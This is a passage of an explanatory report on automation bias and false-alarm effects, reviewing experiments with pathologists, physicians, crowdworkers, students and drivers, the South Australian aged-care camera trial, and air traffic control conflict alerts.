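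Those two figures put a rough limit on the harm. Switching from a wrong answer to the model's right one raises both agreement and accuracy, while switching from a right answer to the model's wrong one raises agreement but lowers accuracy. If each case had one right answer and people moved only towards the model, harmful switches accounted for at most about 3 points of the 14-point rise in agreement, and helpful ones for the other 11. The limit is imprecise because the true gain in accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 14 points.

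A person who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, so acceptance does not always show automation bias. Researchers can account for this by adding a second group that works without the tool, as Skitka did, or by recording each person's own answer before they see the system's. In a 2012 review of healthcare research, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed counting "negative consultations", in which someone has the right answer and then abandons it for the system's wrong one. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the review found rates of 6 to 11 per cent across several medical fields. The review also listed possible causes, including inexperience, overconfidence, workload, trust in the system and screen design, but later research has not settled which of them matter, or where. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical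 systems made a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

Some genetic tests on a tumour work only if enough of the cells in the sample are tumour cells, so pathologists look at the tissue and estimate the percentage. Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who do this kind of work, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage in 20 images, then did the same images again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was a real one, highly accurate on about half the images and well off on many of the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

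The system made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count outright errors, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert had crossed that threshold to agree with the system, which was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38.

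Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. The chance that an expert gives in to wrong advice must be higher, because this error is possible only when the expert was right the first time and the system was wrong. If there were 150 such cases (an invented number), the experts gave in about a quarter of the time. The 7 per cent rate is within the 6 to 11 per cent range in Goddard's review, but this is reassuring only if the earlier studies also divided by all estimates.

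The figure of 38 may also be too high, because nobody did the second round without the system. An expert who puts an image at 24 per cent might put it at 27 a fortnight later without any help, and if the system was also on the wrong side of the line, the change would count as automation bias. A control group that repeated the task without the system would show how often that happens.

Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent: there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. They were worse with the countdown, with an average error of 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Better evidence comes from a measure that uses nearly every estimate:

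- weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20 per cent, the system estimates 40 and she settles on 30, the weight she gives the system's advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, so experts relied on the system somewhat more when hurried. More experienced experts relied on it less, by about 0.06 for each step up a four-step experience scale. People who felt more confident while using the system relied on it more.

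It is hard to say whether 0.5 is too much. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to move about halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice, and that people usually move only about 30 per cent of the way. By that standard the pathologists were close to ideal on average. Worryingly, they also moved towards the system's estimate when it was worse than their own, although less far.

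### Doctors and language models

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares the answers that 46 physicians gave with and without a language model. Across 736 pairs of answers, they were right 70.8 per cent of the time alone and 82.6 per cent of the time with the model. How they treated its advice depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one of the sources it cited supported the answer:

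| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted the model's wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Without a supporting source, these doctors turned down about two-thirds of the good advice they needed, which made them more like the people in most alarm studies, who use the system too little. With a supporting source, they accepted most of the bad advice. A single over-reliance rate for "doctors using AI" would average these two very different behaviours.

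If the source itself caused the change, showing sources would help in 43 more of every 100 cases in which the doctor needed correcting, and do harm in 57 more of every 100 in which the doctor should have kept their original answer. Showing sources would then increase accuracy only if the first kind of case were at least a third more common than the second, which may well be true with a good model and difficult questions.

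But the source may not have caused the whole effect. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, and a doctor who already found the answer convincing might have read its source more generously. Wrong answers with a respectable source are probably also more plausible than those with no source. Researchers could separate these explanations by choosing at random which wrong answers come with a source.

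### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment on a duller task. They paid 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through a crowdwork site, to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Each person saw ten tables, and only the last seven counted towards the results. The suggestions for four of those seven tables were wrong.

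The experiment varied three things at random. Some participants had to type in the correct figure when they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants could win a 75 pence bonus for being among the most accurate tenth.

Only the typing made a clear difference. People who had to type the right figure when they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68 per cent with the typing and 66 per cent without it, and that gap disappeared once Beck and colleagues allowed for differences between participants. The greater tendency to accept suggestions could still matter a great deal to a service in which wrongly accepting a recommendation does more harm than wrongly rejecting one.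 A caseworker who must write a paragraph to overrule a risk score, and nothing to accept it, has a much stronger reason to accept than someone who has to type one number.

Surprisingly, three wrong suggestions in a row did not make people more suspicious, even though changes in reliability had helped the participants in 1993. This is possibly because people who don't notice the first three errors learn nothing from them. Ten minutes of poor automation also gives people more warning than three tables do.

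Beck and colleagues' experiment can show that extra typing makes people accept more suggestions, but not how many of their mistakes the suggestions caused, because no group did the task without them. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. People caught 82 per cent of wrong suggestions with a slip such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of those that came from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Crowdworkers who did not understand those rules might have entered the same wrong figure if the box had been empty.

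A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. The sceptics caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate than the enthusiasts, whose over-reliance Beck and colleagues describe as dangerous. But scepticism had an unusual advantage in this task because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. Rejecting all seven would have scored 57 per cent, and accepting them all 43. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct suggestions. With a tool that is wrong once in twenty cases, the same habit could make them less accurate than the enthusiasts. Experimenters also cannot assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

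### Selective adherence

Two experiments on a public-sector decision found no automation bias. Researchers gave participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants who believed an algorithm had made the prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who believed a human expert had.

The second experiment repeated this test and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype is called selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

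Selective adherence can make a service unfair even when the tool it uses is fair. Suppose a tool wrongly predicts poor performance for ten minority teachers and ten others, and reviewers correct two of the errors in the first group and six in the second. They have corrected eight of the twenty errors, but eight minority teachers still have a wrong prediction against them, compared with four of the others. The tool made the same number of mistakes in both groups, so the difference comes from the reviewers. A service that tracks only how often its staff reject recommendations overall would miss this difference.

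The reviewers might have judged minority teachers more harshly even without a prediction. To distinguish selective adherence from ordinary prejudice, we would need to know how the reviewers would rate the same teachers unaided. The remedy could also differ, because if staff are prejudiced anyway, removing the tool would not help, but a more accurate tool might.

### Why the results disagree

The disagreement is partly about what to compare. Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, while the teacher experiments compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Someone who discards good evidence whenever anybody offers a prediction would show no automation bias in the teacher experiments, but would still make commission errors. A service choosing between software and an expert adviser would want to know whether staff defer more to the software,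 but one that relies on staff to catch the software's mistakes needs to know how often they catch them, even if they would have deferred to an expert just as much.

Automation bias also seems to depend on who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdwork site who had no stake in the task or no knowledge of it. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited them, and three studies with similar participants and tasks found only weak bias. (These counts are approximate because the survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.) The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier research came from people who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

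Beck and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, because offering money for accuracy made no difference. But the bonus was small, only one person in ten could win it, and Beck and colleagues think participants were already trying hard. The pathologists are a better test, because they were experts doing a familiar job, and some still gave up right answers for wrong ones. Expertise probably reduces automation bias without removing it. It may also have a drawback, since the experienced pathologists, who relied less on the system, would have relied less on its good estimates too.

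Differences in the task may explain more. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) argues that the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether people are more likely to show automation bias or its opposite, algorithm aversion. It reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and that being accountable to others reduces it. The 2025 survey similarly notes that most studies that found bias asked people to make predictions, which is harder than describing what is in front of them.

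In all of these tasks, the person may have little to check the advice against. Beck and colleagues' participants usually caught a wrong figure when the right one was visible in the table, but usually missed errors they could find only by applying a rule. This gives some support to that explanation, although the two kinds of error appeared in different tables, which may have differed in other ways. An official who must approve a score for a child's risk of harm may have nothing to check it against even afterwards, because a high score could have been reasonable even if the child is safe two years later.

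## Experiments on how false alarms change people's responses

People can also learn from a system's errors to ignore its alarms. The psychologist Breznitz studied this in *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book of experiments on what he called the false alarm effect. He began with people facing a simple threat, then added complications such as time pressure, another task or a way for people to protect themselves. He focused on the credibility of the next warning, and one chapter covers attempts to restore that credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarm.

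Breznitz was interested in fear as well as behaviour. Later researchers counted how often people responded, which is mainly what a service needs to know, because a care worker may feel no fear when her phone buzzes and still go to look.

### Probability matching

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested how 138 undergraduates responded to alarms during a demanding coordination task in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995). The alarms were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the students answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10 per cent followed an all-or-none strategy.

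Matching works badly for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, a person who answers 75 per cent of them at random makes the right decision 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), whereas a person who answers all of them is right 75 per cent of the time. If 25 per cent are true, a person who matches is again right 62.5 per cent of the time, and one who ignores every alarm is right 75 per cent of the time. In this second case, the person who matches also misses three-quarters of the real events they were warned about. When a missed event does much more harm than a wasted check, answering every alarm may be best in both cases.

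Manzey and colleagues found far fewer people who matched. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies while an alarm flagged containers that might be faulty. They could rework a container or let it pass, but could not check whether the alarm was right. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were true. The experimenters told the students these odds and penalised them equally for reworking a sound container and for passing a faulty one.

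Average response rates rose with the share of true alarms, much as matching would predict. The individual records show something else. Manzey and colleagues classed a strategy as extreme if a student answered, or ignored, at least 90 per cent of alarms. By the second half of the experiment, 35 of the 56 students had one:

| Share of alarms that were true | Answered nearly all | Answered some | Ignored nearly all |
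|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30 or 50% (35 students) | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 70 or 90% (21 students) | 16 | 5 | 0 |

If half the people in a group answer every alarm and half answer none, the average response rate is 50 per cent, so an average cannot show that anyone is matching their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. Even the students who answered some alarms tended to respond more often than alarms were true. They answered 20 per cent when 10 per cent were true, 47 per cent when 30 per cent were true and 66 per cent when half were true. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to dismiss alarms altogether and settled on a compromise.

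The number of people who match seems to depend on the task. Manzey and colleagues cite a later review by Bliss in which at most 12 per cent of participants followed an extreme strategy when they could check an alarm, but up to 52 per cent did so when they could not. When Manzey's students could not check, an extreme strategy was their best option. If 10 per cent of alarms were true, ignoring them all gave the right answer 90 per cent of the time and left more time for the sums. A severe cry-wolf effect can therefore be rational when ignoring a true alarm and responding to a false one carry the same penalty, as they did here.

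### What changes when people can check an alarm

In the second experiment, 80 new students could check any alarm against a reliable picture of the container. A check took about eight seconds and interrupted the sums. The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true only 10 or 30 per cent of the time, none ignored nearly all their alarms and only two ignored more than half. Most checked almost every alarm, even though most checks showed that nothing was wrong.

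As a result, the students with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions. They responded correctly to 98 per cent of alarms when 10 per cent were true, compared with 87 per cent when 90 per cent were true. Students with more reliable alarms often acted on them without checking, so they made more commission errors. But because of the checking, students in the groups where at least half of the alarms were false completed about 19 per cent fewer supply orders than those in the first experiment, who could not check.

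The students also treated equal risks differently. When 90 per cent of alarms were true, many accepted a 10 per cent chance of acting on a false one. When 10 per cent were true, hardly anyone accepted a 10 per cent chance of ignoring a true one, even though the penalty for either mistake was the same.

Manzey and colleagues then lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, but only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms. Adding another task in the fourth experiment did change the result. They also cite earlier work by Bliss and Dunn, where a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect. The worker in the care home can open a picture with one tap, so these experiments suggest that she would keep looking at alerts unless she had too much else to do. The findings are less applicable to a home without pictures, where staff have to walk down the corridor to check each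 alert.

### Whether false alarms also reduce reliance

Meyer claims that false alarms reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance. If false alarms in fact reduce both, staff at a care home that halves its false alerts may be more likely to respond to an alert but check rooms without alerts less often, and so find fewer of the falls that the software misses.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested Meyer's claim in 2007. Manzey and colleagues list that experiment as one of three in which false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. Meyer co-wrote one of the other two. Manzey and colleagues also list four studies that support Meyer's original claim, including an earlier one by Dixon and Wickens.

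Manzey and colleagues' own results support Meyer's position. In their first experiment, the share of alarms that were false ranged from 50 to 90 per cent across three of the groups, yet every student in those groups nearly always did nothing when there was no alarm. In the second experiment, students could check silences as well as alarms. They checked silences least in the group with the most false alarms, where 98 per cent of silences were correct, and significantly more when that figure was 93 per cent, so a small number of misses may be enough to weaken reliance.

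This support is weaker than it looks, because the groups with more false alarms had them only through a lower base rate, which also made the silences more accurate. False alarms could have reduced reliance while the more accurate silences raised it, hiding the effect. The results show that the accuracy of the silences affected reliance more than false alarms did, but not that false alarms had no effect. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to detect such an effect.

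A better test would keep the rate of missed events constant and change only the number of false alarms. For example, two fall detectors might each miss one fall in ten, but one would give five false alerts a night and the other fifty. If staff with the noisier detector checked more rooms where no alert had sounded, the false alerts would have reduced their reliance on it. For now, it seems safest to assume that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and sometimes reliance too.

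### Trust, self-confidence and feedback

People can also misuse a system after they have had a chance to learn its record. According to one explanation, they compare their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves, then follow the system or their own judgment, whichever they trust more. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this with 80 students who sorted faulty products from sound ones, first alone and then with an aid. The aid was better at the task than the students for half of them and worse for the other half. All practised with feedback, but only half continued to learn after each decision whether they had been right.

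Wiczorek and Meyer report the results as d′ scores. If people had no leaning towards either answer, those scores correspond roughly to these shares of correct decisions:

| | Better aid | Worse aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 90% | 70% |
| Student alone | 82% | 82% |
| Student with aid, no feedback | 84% | 79% |
| Student with aid, with feedback | 89% | 79% |

Students with the better aid should have followed it every time. Without feedback they followed it too little, and did not do significantly better than they had alone. Students with the worse aid should have ignored it, but they gave it some weight and did worse than they had alone. Feedback helped only those with the better aid.

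Comparing students' trust in the aids with their confidence in themselves does not explain this pattern well. Students trusted the worse aid less than they trusted themselves, but used it anyway. Their confidence in their own decisions did not predict how much they used either aid. Their trust after practice predicted how much they relied on an aid when it raised no alarm, but not how much they complied when it did. Feedback made people use the aids more without changing their trust ratings.

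Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that the students saw the job as teamwork and felt that both partners should contribute. They did not test this idea, but it would explain why people gave a bad aid too much weight and a good one too little. It also means that a run of false alarms is not the only reason someone might disregard a warning, since only one alarm in ten from the better aid was false.

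### Warnings to drivers

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed drivers short dashcam clips. In their first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and drivers had to say whether it was on the left or the right. A beep helped them answer faster, even when it came a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared. Some hazards had no beep, but there were no false alarms.

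In the second experiment, only half of the clips contained a hazard. For one group of drivers 80 per cent of beeps were true, and for another 50 per cent were. Neither group spotted hazards measurably faster or more accurately with a beep than without one. It was sensible to ignore the less accurate beeps, because half of the clips contained a hazard and a beep that was right half the time gave drivers no information. But drivers who ignored the 80 per cent beeps were disregarding useful information. Those beeps were also more accurate than most real alarms, if Manzey and colleagues are right that alarms in the field are more often false than true.

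False alarms may not be the whole reason. The drivers had nothing to do except watch for hazards, and they already found about 93 per cent of them, so a beep could not help much. The second experiment also had fewer hazards and a different task from the first, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of false alarms.

Several simulator studies that Song and Wolfe discuss had more encouraging results. In three of them, warnings with a false-alarm rate above 20 per cent still made drivers brake sooner than no warning did. In two others, drivers complied about equally often whatever the rate of false alarms. In another, drivers who had learnt to ignore a system because of its false alarms coped better when it missed a hazard than drivers whose system had been perfect until then. That result also counts against Meyer's claim, because the false alarms seem to have reduced reliance.

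Song and Wolfe think the number of false alarms may explain the disagreement. Some of the simulator studies had eight or fewer false alarms in a session, while drivers in their own study heard at least 20. This is plausible, but they did not test anyone with fewer than 20, so they cannot say where a threshold might be. Drivers in a continuous simulation may also have assumed that a warning had some cause they could not see. Lees and Lee's experiment suggests that this assumption would protect their trust.

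Even one false alarm can affect how people respond to the next real one. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), 80 drivers in a simulator each received three alerts to make way for an emergency vehicle, one of which was false. Drivers whose first alert was false delayed the first real emergency vehicle by an average of 8.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. By the third alert, when everyone had experienced one true and one false alert, the average delays were 4.0 and 3.6 seconds, and the difference was not significant.

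The first comparison is imperfect, because drivers who began with a false alert had been on a dull motorway for eight minutes longer when the first real vehicle arrived. Still, their recovery suggests that a single true alert may repair much of the damage a false one does. Staff in the invented monitoring centre would seldom benefit from this, because there are about eleven false alerts for every true one.

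### Four causes of a missed response

Suppose that the phones report a fall in Room 20 and the worker does not go. The log will contain one unanswered alert, which could have any of four causes:

| Cause | Why she does not go | How an experiment could isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | She thinks that the alert is probably false. | Change the share of alerts that are true, and keep the number of alerts and the other work the same. |
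| Overload | She has no time or attention left for it. | Change the amount of other work, and keep the alerts the same. |
| Habituation | She has heard the buzz so often that she no longer notices it. | Change the sound but not its accuracy, and see whether responses recover. |
| Reasoned choice | She thinks that the alert may be true, but the man at the washbasin needs her more. | Change how much each task matters, and keep the alerts and the workload the same. |

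Weibull and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of disbelief, because one earlier alert in a quiet half-hour drive is too little to overload drivers or make them stop noticing the signal.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the students who ignored the most alarms had the fewest to deal with, which rules out overload from the number of alarms. The error rates imply about 42 alarms per 100 containers in the group whose alarms were least often true, and about 73 in the group whose alarms were most often true. But the experiment cannot separate disbelief from a reasoned choice, because a student who knew that 90 per cent of alarms were false and earned points for being right had both reasons to ignore them. In the second experiment, students who faced the same false alarms but could check them looked at nearly every one, so they had neither stopped noticing the alarms nor dismissed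 them.

Weibull and colleagues report that all-or-none responders in earlier research said their strategy was the best way to protect their attention to the main task. People can invent such reasons afterwards, though, so a change in behaviour would be better evidence. In his doctoral thesis, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) studied what appear to be the same 138 students and found that the difficulty of the main task modestly changed how often they answered alarms. Either overload or choice could explain this. An experimenter could separate the two by raising the reward for answering an alarm without changing the difficulty of the main task. People who had been choosing to skip alarms would answer more of them, while people already at their limit could do so only by neglecting the main task.

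The evidence on habituation is thin. Song and Wolfe suggest that their drivers may have got used to the beeps and stopped attending to them. But when a clip contained no hazard, drivers who had heard a beep were quicker to report that it was safe, so they must have been registering the beeps at some level, even though the beeps did not help them find hazards. Bliss found that more urgent alarms modestly changed response rates, but an urgent alarm is both harder to overlook and more important to answer. None of these researchers changed a familiar sound to see whether responses recovered.

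### What laboratory tasks leave out

Habituation may take longer than any of these experiments lasted. Manzey and colleagues used blocks of about 13 minutes, and Weibull and colleagues could not extend their half-hour drive because several participants complained of boredom after 20 minutes. A care worker might hear the same buzz every night for a year, and half an hour of testing cannot show how far her responses would decline or whether a two-week holiday would restore them.

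Real events are also much rarer at work than in these experiments. Even in Manzey and colleagues' group with the most false alarms, a faulty container appeared about every two and a half minutes. Song and Wolfe's drivers saw a hazard in half of the clips, and the researchers note that nobody meets 100 collisions or near-collisions in an hour on a real road. At the invented fall rates used earlier, a home with forty residents would have a fall about once every two or three nights. People are probably more ready to respond when they expect an event at any moment than when they have seen none all week.

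Nobody was hurt when participants in these experiments ignored an alarm. Manzey and colleagues' student participants lost two points for missing a fault and two for reworking a container that had no fault, yet many took more care to avoid misses than needless rework. Real danger might strengthen that caution, so staff could be more responsive than the students. The caution could also wear off after months in which every ignored alert was harmless. The experiments give little reason to prefer either prediction.

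Competing duties are even harder to reproduce. When participants have to stop doing sums to check a container, the experimenters decide what each task is worth and tell them, so the best response can be calculated. A care worker has to decide for herself whether to leave one resident for another, often without knowing whether a colleague is already on the way. Managers may later disagree about whether she chose well.

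## What happened when public services used automated alerts

A year-long trial of automated alerts in two South Australian care homes included most of the conditions that laboratory tasks leave out. Researchers have also studied alerts in air traffic control, emergency call centres and hospitals.

### The South Australian aged-care trial

The trial ran from March 2021 to March 2022 in the aged-care service of Mount Pleasant District Hospital and at Northgate House, a residential mental health service. SA Health, the state's health department, operated both sites. The trial followed a 2015 scandal in which a resident's daughter hid a camera in an Adelaide nursing home and caught a carer abusing her parent. According to an MP's account in South Australian Hansard (2022), the government first planned to include at least five homes, but the original supplier withdrew. SA Health hired the consultancy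 PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to evaluate the trial.

Cameras and microphones covered the common areas and some of the bedrooms. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reports that 41 of the 57 residents, or their guardians, agreed to bedroom recording. An alert reached staff in four steps:

1. Software analysed the pictures and sound for falls, screams, calls for help and a fourth kind of event, first labelled "violence".
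2. When it detected one, it sent a text message to a monitoring centre away from the site.
3. An operator at the centre phoned the home.
4. A member of staff went to see what had happened.

Alalouff reports in *AI video surveillance care home trial produced too many false alarms* that the operators, who could have been a useful first check, did not view any footage. They could not tell a fall from a nurse picking up a slipper, so they passed on every alert. The system did save a recording of each event, starting 90 seconds before it. Privacy may explain why nobody watched these recordings before sending staff to the room, since people who need a lot of care often wash and use the toilet in their bedrooms.

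Over the year, the system produced more than 12,000 alerts that nobody verified as true events, or about 33 a day across the two sites. SA Health and the sites had expected ten a day, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would have taken staff nearly three hours a day.

Most of the 12,000 alerts were probably false, because PwC found that a high percentage came from staff crouching. But an unverified alert could still have been true if nobody answered it, or if a resident had slid off a chair and got up again before anyone arrived.

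In October 2021, after far more false alerts than expected in the first months, the project tried to fix the problem by adding a "sit fall" alert that detected crouching. False alerts then jumped, because care staff often drop to one knee beside a resident and the software classified this as a fall. A worker who knelt to help someone could trigger an alert that sent a colleague to the same room. Staff kneel far more often than residents fall, so even if the software had rarely misclassified kneeling, only a small share of its alerts would have been for real falls.

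The project also turned down the microphones' sensitivity because the homes were noisy, added cameras to cover blind spots, and patched the software to distinguish a person from a coat draped over a chair. The supplier demonstrated movements on site for the software to learn from. InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022) reports that the "violence" label made staff feel accused of abuse, so the project renamed it "assist". Staff could pause the alerts when they had too many to deal with, but this would also silence any true alerts.

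### Why silence was no safer a guide

Between July and December 2021, the system detected less than 2 per cent of the real events at the two sites. Between January and March 2022, it detected 22 per cent, so nearly four out of five real events still produced no alert. PwC treated the increase as a sign that the technology had matured.

Most silences were correct, but they gave staff very little information. If a resident falls in one of every 1,000 room-hours and a detector catches 22 per cent of falls, an hour of silence lowers the chance that the resident has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,280. A worker would be unwise to skip a round because of so small a reduction. PwC's findings, as reported, do not establish whether any workers skipped rounds for this reason.

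The absence of an alert was probably the least reliable sign of safety for the residents who most needed checking. According to PwC, the system was more likely to detect people who moved around their rooms or often called out loudly. A resident who fell and lay still and quiet would do neither. Other people in the room could also block the camera's view.

The 22 per cent figure covers only three months in two small homes, so it may be based on few events. It also leaves out any missed events that nobody discovered, so the true detection rate may be lower.

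### The fall that nobody answered

In the final months, staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least one alert they left unanswered was for a real fall. South Australia's health minister, Chris Picton, said this had become a case of the boy who cried wolf, which implies that staff had stopped believing the alerts. PwC described staff at both sites as overwhelmed by the work of responding, which suggests that they had more alerts than they could handle, though both could easily have been true.

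PwC reported that staff were overwhelmed in the first few months, but that they became unable to answer every alert only in the last few months, when the system had become more accurate. Months of false alerts may have made staff less willing to respond. But new employees had also joined without knowing that the trial had begun, and the "sit fall" alert had added to the work.

Accounts of the trial also differ in the strength of their claims. The government told parliament in a written answer (South Australian Hansard, *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*) that staff "were unable to respond to the alerts", whereas PwC said they could not respond to every alert. In its *Review into technology and closed-circuit television in aged care* (2022), the charity Dementia Australia took the trial to suggest that video surveillance may disrupt care and so reduce its quality. The disruption is well supported, since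 staff said that false alerts took time from residents and from giving out medicines, but PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse.

An opposition politician defended the trial by arguing that giving some residents too much attention was better than doing nothing. PwC found that residents were generally unconcerned by the false alerts and some took comfort from the extra visits. But a visit to one resident takes a worker away from another, so the defence would be stronger if the homes had hired people to make the extra visits.

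PwC also warned against drawing broad conclusions. It had not assessed the technology's capability, and it thought the project might have underestimated how long the software would need to adapt to a care home. It advised more testing in realistic conditions before anyone used such a system across a whole site. The trial is good evidence of what can happen when a service introduces a detector before it works well, but weaker evidence of how staff would treat a better one. The government switched the system off after the evaluation, having spent A$839,564.

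### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers also get many alerts they do not need, yet they seem to cope much better. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to get closer than the rules allow. After several incidents in which controllers seemed not to respond properly to alerts, officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked for research into the problem.

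*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings that an aircraft was too low, comparing the time of each alert with recordings of what controllers said. In the table below, "en-route" centres handle aircraft between airports, while terminal facilities handle them near airports.

| | En-route centres | Terminal facilities |
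|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts with no response | 62% | 44% |
| Low-altitude warnings with no response | 91% | 61% |

None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, which is when a controller lets aircraft get too close. In 67 per cent of the conflicts that controllers responded to, they had already seen the problem and acted before the alert.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning they gave the controller no useful information. They seem to have counted an alert as useful only if the controller acted after it. At the en-route centres, 38 per cent of conflict alerts had a response, and a third of those responses came after the alert, so about 13 per cent of alerts would count as useful. This method would also count a true alert as a nuisance if the controller wrongly ignored it. The absence of operational errors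 suggests that controllers wrongly ignored few true alerts, if any.

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect. They used radar tracks from around 495 conflict alerts to work out which alerts were true and whether the controller had changed an aircraft's course. They found that 45 per cent of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 per cent. An earlier conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, gives slightly different totals and specifies that the data came from five facilities.

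When Wickens and colleagues looked at true alerts separately, they found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more of the true ones or were slower to respond to them. These centres did have more alerts without a response, but that alone does not show a cry-wolf effect, because a false alert usually needs no response. Controllers who answered every true alert and no false ones would leave 28 per cent of alerts unanswered at one centre and 58 per cent at another.

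The study is reassuring about typical behaviour but less so about rare failures. About 270 of the alerts were true, given the 45 per cent false-alert rate. Even if controllers had answered all of them, the real rate of ignored true alerts could still be about one in 90, and one ignored alert can be enough for a disaster. The study also compared only five facilities, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. The alarms on Washington's Metro, covered in a later section, show that control-room staff can learn to dismiss an important warning.

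Allendoerfer and colleagues advised the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because so many could desensitise controllers, while Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to how the system generates alerts. Their evidence conflicts less than their advice does, because many alerts can be useless without making controllers ignore the useful ones. Reducing the useless alerts could still be worthwhile if they waste time. The studies may overlap, since both include five en-route centres and Wickens commented on the FAA team's analysis.

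### Why controllers might differ from care workers

A controller can check an alert about two aircraft with a glance, because they are already on the screen and the controller is already working to keep them apart. In the aged-care trial, staff were doing something else when they got a phone call about a room they could not see, and they had to walk there to find out whether the call was justified. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study also rarely ignored alarms when they could check them easily.

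This explanation implies that controllers should do worse when they can't easily see a conflict for themselves, and Wickens and colleagues found some evidence of this. When the aircraft's paths made a conflict hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system's silence and complied less with its alerts, even though alerts could help them most in these cases. Wickens and colleagues recommended changing the system to deal with such conflicts.

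The share of false alerts may also matter. It was probably much higher in the care homes than at any of the five American centres. But air traffic controllers in West Africa have had no recorded accident or incident, even though their share of false alerts was probably higher still. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), three experienced controllers reviewed 315 conflict alerts from January to November 2023 and found that only two were true.

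Most of the false alerts occurred when the system treated one aircraft as two that were about to collide. It combined radar with position reports broadcast by the aircraft, and sometimes made this error when the two sources did not match. Other false alerts occurred when controllers had closed an aircraft's record just before the aircraft left their airspace.

Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said that false alerts increased their workload. Nineteen also said that they usually analysed an alert before acknowledging it, but seven said that they suppressed the alerts because there were so many, even though the alerts are meant to be one of the last barriers to a collision. These answers depend on how accurately the controllers described their own habits.

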